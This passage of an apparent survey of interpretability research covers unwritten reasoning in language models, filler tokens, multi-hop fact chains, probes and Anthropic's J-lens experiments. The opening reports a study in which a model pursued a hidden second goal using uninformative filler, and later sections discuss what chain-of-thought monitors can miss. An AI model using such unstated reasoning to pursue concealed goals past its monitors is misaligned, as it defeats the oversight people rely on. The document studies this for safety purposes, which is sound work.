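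Baherwani and colleagues then gave Opus 4.5 a hidden second goal, which was to satisfy a condition in modular arithmetic alongside its main task. With filler, the model met the condition without losing accuracy on the main task. The filler was the same for every question, so reading it would reveal nothing about either goal. The researchers do not claim that a model could evade a monitor this way in realistic work. Their attempts to train Qwen3-235B to make better use of filler produced no lasting benefit.

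Repeating the prompt also lets a model process the text again after seeing the question. A model processes each token using only the text up to that point, so if a list precedes the question, the model processes the list before it has seen the question. In a second copy, it can use the whole first copy when processing every token. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested seven models on a range of benchmarks and asked them not to reason. Repetition helped significantly in 47 of 70 comparisons and never hurt significantly. The largest gains came where reading order matters most. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, for example, went from 21% to 97% at naming the 25th person in a list of 50. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help. These were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, and Greenblatt also found no benefit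 from filler in GPT-4o.

When Leviathan and colleagues let the models think step by step, repeating the question made no significant difference in 22 of 28 comparisons. Written reasoning often begins by restating the question, so the model already has a second copy.

### Chains of facts

A maths problem may be solvable in many ways, which makes it hard to say what the model must have computed. Questions that chain one fact to another give researchers more control. For example, Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026) asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. If the model is allowed to write out its steps, it can print "86", which then enters at the first layer like any other token. Otherwise, it has to get from Tesla to 86 in some layer and from 86 to radon in the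 layers above. A model may know both facts and still fail, for instance if it can look up elements only in layers before the one where 86 appears.

A correct answer to a multi-step question doesn't show that a model worked out the intermediate step if it could have reached the answer another way. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, includes the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "United States" without working out the year, because those words often appear near Johansson's name or because the United States is a likely answer to many questions. Yang and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have occurred together in the training data.

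*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) used a stricter method. It trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts, so that no document could contain the combination. The models failed to chain two invented facts but could chain an invented fact with a real one. Greenblatt infers that facts added by later training behave differently from those learned in the original training, and that a fair test should use real facts.

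His own questions combine real facts that few people would ever put together. He wrote them so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%, and he avoided phrases such as "the 17th US president", which a model may treat as another name for Andrew Johnson. He also checked that the model knew the separate facts, and Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single steps right.

With filler, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step ones, compared with 46% and 18% without it. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7% with filler, and GPT-4 got 9.7% and 3.9%. On four-step questions, every model was at or near chance. When Opus 4.5 could write out its reasoning, it got more than 95% right at every length, including four steps, though it did worse than Opus 4 when it had to answer at once. The Gemini scores are slightly uncertain because users can't switch off its reasoning.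 Greenblatt counted any reply that came with reasoning as wrong, and put the chance that hidden reasoning had seriously inflated the scores at a little under 10%.

Opus 4.5 may struggle more with recalling one fact after another from its weights than with chaining them. When he put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated them along with the question, it followed two and three steps perfectly and four steps more than 75% of the time. Small models struggle more with recall. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) asked for a birth year that a model could find only by way of another person. Even after training on a trillion tokens, only transformers with 8 billion weights reached about 50%. Most models scored close to random guessing, although all of them scored at least 99% when asked for a birth year directly.

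Rohan Subramani suspected that GPT-6 Astra owed its scores to having seen the test problems in training, so in September 2026 he made up new questions. The most useful is one he shortened a link at a time. A capital city's airport bears the name of an inventor, and the model has to count the letters in the surname and give the element with the matching atomic number. The easiest version names the capital, Belgrade, and the harder ones describe it through the river it stands on. He compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol and ran each version 20 or 50 times per model:

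| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. He no longer thinks Astra had just seen the answers. But a person who knew the facts could answer his questions in under two minutes, so the half-hour horizon from maths doesn't apply to chains of recall. Both models scored zero on a cipher whose rule they had to infer from one worked example.

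Subramani suspects that Astra loops its layers, which would give it several chances to reach the layers where a needed fact is stored. Raschka, writing the same month, treated the looped design as a rumour. If Astra does loop its layers, one of its forward passes is not equivalent to one in Opus 4.5, and part of the jump between the two models comes from architecture. The interface reported no reasoning tokens in any of Subramani's 540 Astra samples, and he adds that a model secretly writing out its reasoning should not have failed the hardest questions.

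### What a right answer leaves open

A correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it, because different computations can give the same result. Opus 4.5 may have multiplied 7 × 5 × 3 for the octopus question, or it may have remembered that eight things can pair up in 105 ways. The chained questions narrow this down, because with shortcuts ruled out, the model very probably had "86" in some form before reaching radon. They don't show what form it took. Attempts to translate silent solutions to maths problems into sentences have so far recovered hints more often than a coherent line of working.

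The tests also can't show whether the model could have stated what it did. It can state the steps in the chained questions, since it writes them out correctly when allowed to, and it left them out because the instructions told it to. This limitation comes partly from how people build such tests. They need answers they can mark, so they assemble questions from steps they can state themselves, and a hunch of the kind Lee describes would never get into the test set. Of the five things that "cannot be read out" may mean, the results bear on the weakest, that the model did not state its reasoning. They also show that the amount it leaves unstated can be large, and that this amount grew quickly during 2026.

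Low scores should also be interpreted cautiously, because a small change in the prompt can change them a lot. When asked to add two facts, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, Opus 4.5 went from 64.7% to 84.7% when the prompt gave no solved examples but repeated the question five times. An agent's context usually contains plenty of text that could serve the same purpose as filler, so Greenblatt considers the scores with filler the more realistic guide to risk. Someone who supervises an agent by reading its output should assume that it can take a few steps of reasoning without writing them down.

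## Probes that find more in activations than in outputs

Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on a model's activations to check whether they contain a particular piece of information, such as whether a statement is true. If the probe is more accurate than the model's own answers, the activations contain information that the answers leave out. The method is about a decade old. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe 2016 to 2019 as its most productive period, when researchers looked for syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length in the layers of language models.

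### Training and scoring a linear probe

Researchers run the model on many labelled examples and save the activation at one layer and one token position for each. A linear probe multiplies every number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Training changes only w and b, not the language model. For each example, whose label y is 1 or 0, training adds a small multiple of (y − p)h to w and the same multiple of (y − p) to b.

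Suppose an activation has two numbers, h = (2, −1), and comes from a true statement, so y = 1. With w = (0.5, 0.3) and b = 0, the total is 0.5 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.7, and the probe gives a probability of 0.67 that the statement is true. A training step of size 0.1 changes w to about (0.57, 0.27) and b to about 0.03, which raises the probability for the same activation to 0.71. If a single direction in activation space separates true statements from false ones, w will point in such a direction after many steps over all the examples.

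Researchers then test the probe on examples they kept out of training. Many report the AUC, which is the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. If a probe gives 0.9 and 0.6 to two true statements, and 0.7 and 0.2 to two false ones, it ranks the true statement higher in three of the four true-false pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The AUC doesn't depend on the cutoff between yes and no, because it uses only the order of the scores.

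### Controls

A probe's high score means little by itself, because an activation has thousands of numbers and a probe trained on only a few hundred examples can easily memorise them all. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same kind of probe on a second task, in which each word in the vocabulary is given a random label. The language model could not have represented these labels, so a probe could succeed only by memorising which word went with which label. They called the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the random one its selectivity. Linear probes and small neural networks did about equally well at naming parts of speech, but the networks learned far more of the random labels, so their accuracy on parts of speech was weaker evidence about the activations.

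Another check is to test the probe on topics its training examples did not cover. A truth probe trained only on statements about cities may have learned something specific to cities rather than truth in general.

Researchers also need to compare a probe with a baseline that uses only the text. An activation almost always determines its prompt, so the probe may just be detecting the wording. *Before the Choice* (2026) looked for signs that a model choosing between two options also represents what the rejected one would have led to. The probe got 2.0% of test pairs right, while a baseline without activations, using seven features of the text and the model's choice, got 19.5%.

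Another useful check is to run the probe on an untrained network. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probing and other methods can produce plausible findings in neural networks with random weights. They compare this to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found responses to social emotions in a dead salmon.

### Facts that a model recognises but does not produce

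Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether models know more facts than they express. For each question, they paired each correct answer with each wrong one. Their measure of knowledge, K, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. With two correct phrasings and five wrong answers, there are ten pairs, and a scoring method that orders eight of them correctly gives K = 0.8.

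K depends on where the scores come from. External scores use only the probabilities the model gives to tokens, such as its probability of writing the answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe on the model's activations for the question and a candidate answer. By the paper's definition, a model has hidden knowledge if its internal K is clearly higher than every external K.

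The researchers tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions about authors, spouses, record labels and manufacturers, sampling 1,000 answers per question. The internal K was higher for all three models, by a relative 40% on average, with gaps from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The researchers then added the correct answer to the candidates, and on 9% of the questions the probe ranked it above every wrong answer, even though the model had not produced it in any of the 1,000 samples.

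These results concern recognition, which is easier than recall. Someone who can't remember who wrote a novel may still pick the name from a list, and here the researchers supplied the name. Using the probe to choose among sampled answers improved accuracy by 12% in relative terms. A further 40% gain was not possible because the model never sampled the right answers. An agent writing notes has the same difficulty because it must come up with the missing idea without a list to choose from.

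For those questions, the model was nearly unable to state the fact when asked, though the researchers tried only one wording of each question. The facts are easy to put into words. They are also in the weights, so they would survive a handoff but remain just as inaccessible.

### Right verdicts behind wrong answers

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave 1,200 logic problems to Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model. Each problem listed some premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. In half of them, the researchers made one change to the conclusion so that it no longer followed. The model answered YES to all 1,200.

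A linear probe on its activations nevertheless separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96. Its test problems came from logical structures that it had not seen in training. The table compares it with readers that had access to other information:

| What the reader uses | AUC |
|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.76 |
| A separate text encoder | 0.64 |
| The model's activations | 0.96 |
| The model's scores for YES and NO | 0.89 |
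| The model's answers | 0.50 |

The probe also reached 0.90 on 73 invalid conclusions that used essentially the same words as the valid ones in a different order. Its score was only slightly above chance in the first few layers and rose through the middle of the network. If the wording alone had been enough to distinguish valid from invalid conclusions, the probe would probably have scored well in the early layers.

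So the model computed the verdict, which could also be read from its output scores. The last layer gives a score to YES and a score to NO, and the YES score minus the NO score ranked the conclusions nearly as well as the probe did. Suppose this difference is 9 and 6 for two valid conclusions, and 7 and 2 for two invalid ones. The order is mostly right, but every difference is above zero, so the model answers YES each time. Villuri and colleagues corrected this by moving the threshold, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Putting four solved examples in the prompt raised it to 82%. In a model with 8 billion weights, the probe's AUC was only 0.008 higher than that of the model's own scores. Most of the gap between the probe and the model's answers therefore came from a bias towards YES, which a better prompt could remove.

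Villuri and colleagues found a slightly larger gap between the probe and the model's outputs in a task about an ant moving on a grid. After short paths, a probe could check a proposed final position with an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the model's scores. After long paths, both were close to guessing. They also tested the more common design, in which a model writes an answer and a probe predicts whether it is correct. Ten features of the visible answer predicted correctness at least as well as the probe. Gekhman and colleagues' probe also judged answers whose text was visible, so features of that text could explain some of the gap they found.

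*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same bias in a larger model, Qwen3.5-9B. The model answered "yes" almost every time to some questions about chains of relations, although a linear probe could recover the right answer from its activations. But the probe's AUC on reworded problems fell from 0.98 at size 16 to 0.75 at size 64 and 0.54 at size 256. This drop fits the limits on what a fixed number of layers can compute, although a nonlinear probe might have found answers that the linear one missed.

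The gap is harder to explain as a simple bias when the prompt contradicts common sense. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) asked eight models, with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, 80 questions about imaginary worlds, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. The models answered 35% to 53% correctly. For every model, a linear probe on its activations got at least 96.9% right.

The researchers trained this probe only on questions where the evidence in the prompt agreed with common sense. If the probe had learned to detect the commonsense answer, it would have failed on questions where the two conflicted. It also beat a probe trained on shuffled labels by 30 to 36 percentage points. Applying the model's final readout to the same middle-layer activations gave only 50% to 58%, so the information was present but not yet in the form of an answer. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the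 causal words in the prompt can help the probe but argue that these words don't explain the whole result.

A model that gives the wrong verdict when it answers immediately can sometimes reach the right one by writing out its reasoning. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) tested ten models on judging whether arguments were valid. Plausibility swayed all ten when they answered immediately. When they wrote out their reasoning, it had less influence and all ten scored above 89%.

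### Decisions and important steps in a chain of thought

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's decision can be detected before its reasoning begins, which matters to supervisors who hope to see the model reach a decision in its chain of thought. The two main models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, received requests and descriptions of software tools, and had to decide whether to call a tool. Linear probes predicted this choice from the activation just before the first reasoning token. The AUC was above 0.90 for both models on each of two sets of requests, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases.

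The probe's reading at that point agreed more than 80% of the time with its reading at the end of the reasoning, and that final reading almost always matched what the model did. The AUC dropped soon after the reasoning began and then recovered. This could mean that the model reconsidered, or just that the information was harder to read in the middle of a sentence.

A decision can be predictable before the model has made it. Some requests came with no tools and others with irrelevant ones, so someone who saw only the prompt could often guess whether the model would call a tool. The probe should therefore be compared with a text-only classifier rather than with chance, which is too easy to beat.

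Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, asked which steps in a finished chain of thought matter. They took correct solutions to maths problems by five open reasoning models and deleted sentences one at a time. They kept a deletion if the model still got the right answer in at least four of five attempts and the remaining steps were still something it might plausibly have written. They chose the order of deletion in three ways: by gradients from inside the model, which measure how strongly each step influences later ones; by the judgement of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which saw only the text; and at random.

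Averaged over the five models, deletion guided by gradients left 26% of the steps on one set of problems and 24% on the other. Deletion in Gemini's order left 38% and 37%, so Gemini was worse at finding steps to remove. But random deletion left only 28% and 27%, and for one model on one set it left fewer steps than the gradients did. Gemini did worse than random deletion in every comparison, so its poor result is better evidence about Gemini or the procedure than about how much can be learned from the text.

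Their probe gives better evidence. It predicted whether a step was important from the activations for that step alone, before the model had written the steps that would depend on it. The probe was right about 80% of the time or more, while Gemini was right at most 60% of the time, even though it could read the preceding reasoning. But the probe was trained on many examples and Gemini was given none. Smaller text models that were also trained on examples scored between the two.

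The signal also wasn't limited to the model that wrote the reasoning. When a second model read the same text, a probe on its activations predicted the important steps just as well. The text therefore contained the information, but a language model had to process the text to make the information easy to extract. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* that the wording of a step only partly reveals how much it contributed to the result.

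### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

Researchers choose the labels for a probe, and training finds whatever in the activations predicts those labels. The model may never use that information. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) therefore treats probing as an upper bound on the relevant information that a model could use, though the bound covers only information that the probe can read.

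A powerful probe can also compute the answer itself, as in the example of 37 × 48. Linear probes reduce this risk because they can only take a weighted sum of the activations. Nikankin and colleagues used a small neural network as their probe, but a linear probe on the same activations was only 2 to 5 percentage points less accurate on their larger set of problems, so the network did little of the computation itself.

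Showing that the model uses the information takes an intervention. Esakkiraja and colleagues took the average activation before tool calls, subtracted the average before other replies, and added multiples of the difference v to new activations:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards calling a tool, and a negative one pushes it away. At the strongest settings, these pushes reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions by models that reasoned before acting. Pushing along an unrelated direction of similar size reversed none. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", and the only available tool set the volume. Without the push, Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play music. With it, the model reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

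The direction therefore influences the decision. But a multiple of 12 moves the activation twelve times the average distance between the two groups, which may be well outside its normal range. With a multiple of 4, Qwen3-4B changed only 10% to 16% of its decisions on the first set of requests. The researchers also kept adding the vector while the model wrote its reasoning, so their experiment can't show that the model's state before the first token had already determined the decision.

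Ding and Zhang got mixed results from editing activations in a 7-billion-weight model. They compared the model's predictions for pairs of questions with cause and effect swapped. Removing one direction from an activation reduced the difference between the predictions by 96%, compared with 32% for a control direction and almost nothing for a random one. So the model was using that direction to tell the questions apart. But pushing the activation along it did not reliably change the answer. Copying in the whole activation from a matching commonsense question corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers, though the copied activation came from near the end of the network and probably included the other question's answer.

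The other studies meet the objection to different degrees. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, copying late activations from the original problem into the reworded one often restored the answer, but something may already have gone wrong in earlier layers. Villuri and colleagues recovered most of the verdicts from the model's own output scores, so the information must have reached the last layer. Gekhman and colleagues' measure only compares rankings, which can't show whether the model uses the hidden fact. Nikankin and colleagues deleted steps from the text, which shows that the steps matter but not that the model uses the signal their probe found.

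Probes can often read a variable from a model's activations even when interventions along the same directions fail. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) examined Pythia, a family of open models with saved versions from different stages of training. A probe could read the target variables almost perfectly from the earliest version tested, but pushing activations along the same directions had no detectable effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports a similar result for Gemma. A failed push doesn't prove that the information is unused, because the model may use it through another direction or several at once. But it does show that a high probe score alone can't support the claim that a model reasons with what the probe reads.

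### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

All these probes depend on labels, so they can find only what researchers can already name, but Lee's argument concerns insights that no one has yet put into words. The best example of extracting such an insight comes from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero's activations for concepts they had not specified in advance. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. The researchers paired activations from the continuations it preferred (h⁺) with activations from worse ones (h⁻), and looked for a vector v such that v · h⁺ ≥ v · h⁻ for as many pairs as possible. They favoured vectors with few non-zero entries. Each vector was a candidate concept, defined by the positions that scored highly on it.

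Many such vectors could be useless or already familiar to people, so the researchers filtered them. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, and kept the concept only if that version then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. They also kept only the concepts that activations from AlphaZero's own games accounted for better than activations from strong human players' games.

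Four grandmasters then solved puzzles that illustrated the remaining concepts, studied further positions along with AlphaZero's choices, and tried new puzzles. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the new puzzles than in the first ones. They had no definitions of the concepts and learned from examples. The sample was small, and some of the improvement may have come from practice or from getting used to AlphaZero's style.

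Even so, this is direct evidence that people can learn something from a model's activations before anyone can put it into words. Asking only for a verbal description would have missed this way of learning. The Jacobian lens and decoders that translate activations into sentences can also work without a fixed set of labels, but they return words, and these concepts came without names.

Parts of the method could work for language models. Researchers could compare activations from an agent's successful and failed attempts, find examples that share a pattern, and test whether another model improves after seeing them. An agent could then pass on the examples instead of describing the pattern.

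Each of these steps is much easier in chess than in science. AlphaZero can produce as many pairs of better and worse continuations as researchers need, and its search can evaluate new moves quickly. A scientific hunch may arise only once, from a failed experiment, and it may take months to find out whether it was right. AlphaZero also learned its concepts over a very long training run and stored them in its weights, whereas Lee is worried about what an agent picks up in one session, where there may be too few examples to find a direction. And because Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that a student network could learn, their success with grandmasters doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge can't be taught this way.

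## Which internal states a model can report and reason with

A probe's high score doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds. Anthropic's interpretability researchers have instead traced the steps a model takes to reach an answer, and then edited those steps. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) presents attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. To draw such a graph, researchers split the activations into features, which are directions that often correspond to something a person can recognise, and estimate how strongly the features influenced one another on a single prompt. As Zahedi, Zhu and Wu recount in *MicroLens* (2026), Haiku represented "Texas" internally when completing "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and answered "Sacramento" when Anthropic's researchers replaced that representation with one for California. Haiku also planned rhymes,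 choosing the last word of a line before writing the rest of the line.

In both cases the model used a step that it didn't write down. But an attribution graph describes one computation on one prompt, and doesn't show whether the model could have put "Texas" into words in another context. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied that question in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The title refers to a theory from neuroscience. According to the theory, many specialised processes run in parallel in the brain, and a thought becomes reportable when it enters a small shared workspace that all of them can access. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several close parallels between the human workspace and what the researchers found in Claude, discuss their limits and propose further tests in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*.

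### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, starts from a small change to an activation. Suppose someone adds a tiny vector δ to the residual stream hₗ at layer l. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final-layer residual stream at that position and at every later one. If δ is small enough, the effect is almost exactly linear, so a matrix can describe it:

change in h_final ≈ (∂h_final / ∂hₗ) δ

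This matrix is the Jacobian. Each entry measures how much one number in the final vector changes when one number in the earlier vector changes slightly.

On a single prompt, the Jacobian mixes two things: the model's general disposition to talk about a concept, and the use it is making of the concept at that moment. In the prompt about the animal that spins webs, a push towards "spider" makes "8" more likely. In most other texts, it makes the word "spider" more likely, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average the Jacobian over positions, over all later positions it affects, and over a thousand prompts of ordinary text:

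Jₗ = average of ∂h_final / ∂hₗ

To read an activation, they multiply it by Jₗ, which stands in for all the remaining layers, and then apply the model's own last step. That step normalises the vector and multiplies it by the fixed output matrix, here called W, which has one row per token:

lens(hₗ) = softmax(W · norm(Jₗhₗ))

The softmax turns the resulting token scores into probabilities.

A toy model with two numbers per activation and a two-word vocabulary shows the arithmetic, without the normalisation. Let the row of W for "spider" be (1, 0) and the row for "ant" be (0, 1), and let Jₗ have the rows (0.5, 1) and (1, 0). For the activation h = (1, 2), Jₗh = (2.5, 1), so "spider" scores 2.5 and "ant" scores 1. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out Jₗ and applies W directly to the activation. It scores "spider" 1 and "ant" 2, which puts the wrong animal first, because it decodes every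 layer as if it encoded words in the same way as the final layer.

Another method, the tuned lens, trains a map from each layer to the model's final prediction. It predicts the next token better than the J-lens, but tends to skip the intermediate steps. On a prompt that required the model to think of Mars and then give its colour, the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the layers, while the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". Across six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the J-lens found those steps more often than either of the other lenses.

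The lens is defined to find directions that make the model say words, so it's no surprise that its results are related to what the model says. The lens alone also can't show that all of a model's reasoning is verbalizable, because it would miss any reasoning that wasn't. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes a related complaint in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*. He argues that a method built on reportability is unfalsifiable as a way to track consciousness. That objection matters less here, because the question is about reportability itself. The informative experiments test whether the model also reasons with these directions, and whether it can reason without them.

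### The J-space and the coordinate swap

A token's J-lens vector at layer l is its row of the matrix WJₗ. In the toy model, the vector for "spider" is (0.5, 1) and the vector for "ant" is (1, 0). A real vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so a mixture of enough J-lens vectors could reproduce practically any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of positively weighted sums of only a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25.

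An algorithm searches for the few vectors that best approximate a given activation. Their sum is the activation's J-space component, and the remainder is its non-J-space component. Whether something belongs to the J-space depends on how few word vectors are needed to approximate it, so no particular block of numbers in the activation belongs to the J-space.

The coordinate swap exchanges one concept for another. Researchers work out how much of two J-lens vectors, v₁ and v₂, an activation contains, exchange the two amounts and leave the remainder r alone:

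h = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + r becomes h′ = c₂v₁ + c₁v₂ + r

In the toy model, h = (1, 2) consists of two units of "spider" and none of "ant". The swap replaces these with two units of "ant", so h becomes (2, 0), and the lens then gives "spider" 1 and "ant" 2. The same edit changed Claude's answer from 8 legs to 6.

### Reporting a concept

In the simplest experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, the lens ranked "Soccer" highly. When they swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby", the model reported that it had thought of rugby.

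The way they built the lens could have produced this result, so they repeated the test with concept vectors obtained without it. They asked the model about a concept, recorded the activation just before its reply, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. Then they split each concept vector into its J-space component and the remainder. The J-space component held only 6% to 7% of the variance, a measure of the vector's squared size. They scaled both parts to the same strength and used each for swaps. The J-space component put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

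Even that 5% depended on the J-space. A change outside it can lead later layers to work out the concept again and write it into the J-space. When the researchers held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values throughout the network, the rest of the vector had no effect. They found a similar result when they implanted a concept and asked the model whether it noticed anything.

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, compared a J-lens direction with a probe in Minerva-7B, an Italian model. When a question assumed a falsehood, the model went along with it for 18 of 25 facts. In 25 cases where the model gave the false answer but the lens could still find the true one, removing the J-lens direction for the false word restored the correct answer 11 times, while removing the direction of a probe that detected truth with 77% accuracy never restored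 it. This agrees with the finding that a readable direction may have no effect, but it is weaker evidence about reasoning, because removing the direction for a word may only make the model less able to say that word.

### Reasoning through unspoken steps

That objection doesn't apply when the edited word is never part of the answer. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Claude planned to rhyme it with "fight" and ended the couplet with "the coming fight". When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the planned "fight" with "light", the couplet ended with "the morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, so the model was using the planned ending to choose the words that led up to it.

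Another prompt told the model about its earlier choices between A and B and whether the last result had made it happy or sad, then asked it to choose again. At the prompt's final full stop, the lens showed words such as "repeat" after a happy result and words such as "switch" after a sad one. Swapping the two strategies reversed the choice in both directions, even though the model answered with only a single letter.

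On 50 two-step factual questions, swapping the unspoken intermediate concept produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This swap took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the answer itself, so the model was using the intermediate concept before it had the answer. If the swap had instead changed the answer directly, because the vector for "spider" already contains some "8", both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

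The most important test for the claim about hidden reasoning again used vectors from outside the lens. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers averaged activations from prompts that implied the same unspoken concept, such as China, and subtracted the average across all concepts. They then split the result and swapped each part. The table compares this test with the earlier test of reporting.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming a chosen item: new word in the top five | Two-step questions: new answer ranked first |
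|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Everything else | 5% | 28% |
| Everything else, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space component typically explained only 10% to 15% of the variance of these vectors, but it changed the answer as well as the J-lens vectors did. The rest of each vector changed the answer in 28% of trials. This fell to 6% when the J-space was held fixed, so most of that effect also passed through the J-space. So the model reasons with a concept like China mostly in a form that it could also put into words.

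Opus 4.5 silently worked through a longer chain, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The lens ranked 21 first about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only near the end. The researchers confirmed this order by copying activations between prompts, which showed that the same depths mattered for the answer.

Claude can also calculate while it writes something else. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" in the middle of the word "crookedly", but the copied sentence contained no sign of the calculation.

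Anthropic asked the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda to review the work. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, he considers whether "France" and "Paris" might share a general direction for Frenchness, which the model combines with a request for a capital city, so that there is no second step. He thinks the difference in depth between the two swaps makes this unlikely, though the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts in his replication with Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He found no good alternative explanation for the choice between A and B.

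Zahedi and colleagues had even higher success rates with the small open model Gemma-3-4B. For questions like the one about Dallas, swapping the state at the city's token gave the new state's capital in 92% of 40 trials. For cities outside the United States, swapping the country worked in 98% of trials. Random edits never worked. Swaps using the logit lens's directions worked in only 38% and 25% of trials. This answers part of a criticism, which *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* attributes to Hoel, that the older logit lens already captures much of the structure.

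But the researchers also found that a word may appear in the lens without playing a part in the model's reasoning. "Texas" appeared both at the Dallas token and, later, at the last token of the prompt. When they swapped it for another state at the last token, the model gave the new state's capital in at most 8% of trials. On the Dallas question, it answered "California", as if the swap had edited its reply instead of its reasoning. A chart of lens readings would not reveal this difference, because it would show "Texas" in both places.

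*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) extends the test to models that take images as well as text. In 40 cases that started from a picture of a national flag, editing the concepts the paper found could change the model's final answer to a question about the country's capital.

### Tasks that run without the J-space

Information can also guide what a model writes without passing through the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages that never named the language they were written in, and swapped that language for another in the J-space. When they swapped Spanish for French, the model reported that a Spanish passage was in French. It named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, and its answer for the old currency changed from the peseta to the franc.

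When asked to continue the passage, however, the model still wrote fluent Spanish and still noticed a French sentence inserted into the text. The lens showed "Spanish" in every version of the task, but the model used it only to report the language or to look up something related to it. The same pattern held across eight passages.

In the line-length task, the count does not even appear in the lens until someone asks for it. While Claude was only breaking lines, swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties did not move the breaks. When asked how long a line was, Claude answered 46, and the same swap changed the answer to 65. When asked only for the first letter of the number, Claude answered F, and the swap changed that to S, so the number was in the J-space even though Claude never wrote it.

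In these experiments, the model can continue a familiar pattern automatically, but it brings the same information into the J-space when a question requires using it in an arbitrary new way. Gurnee and colleagues say they cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space. Given a sentence that hinted at France, the model could still name the country after they removed "France" from the earlier workspace layers. But when they asked for a country that the sentence did not describe, it wrongly answered "France" about five times as often as it had before the removal, apparently because it needed the concept to avoid giving that answer.

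### Removing the J-space

To test the J-space as a whole, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every token position, across bands of layers of different widths. They kept any direction whose word was among the ten most likely next tokens, to disrupt the reasoning and not the choice of output. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero.

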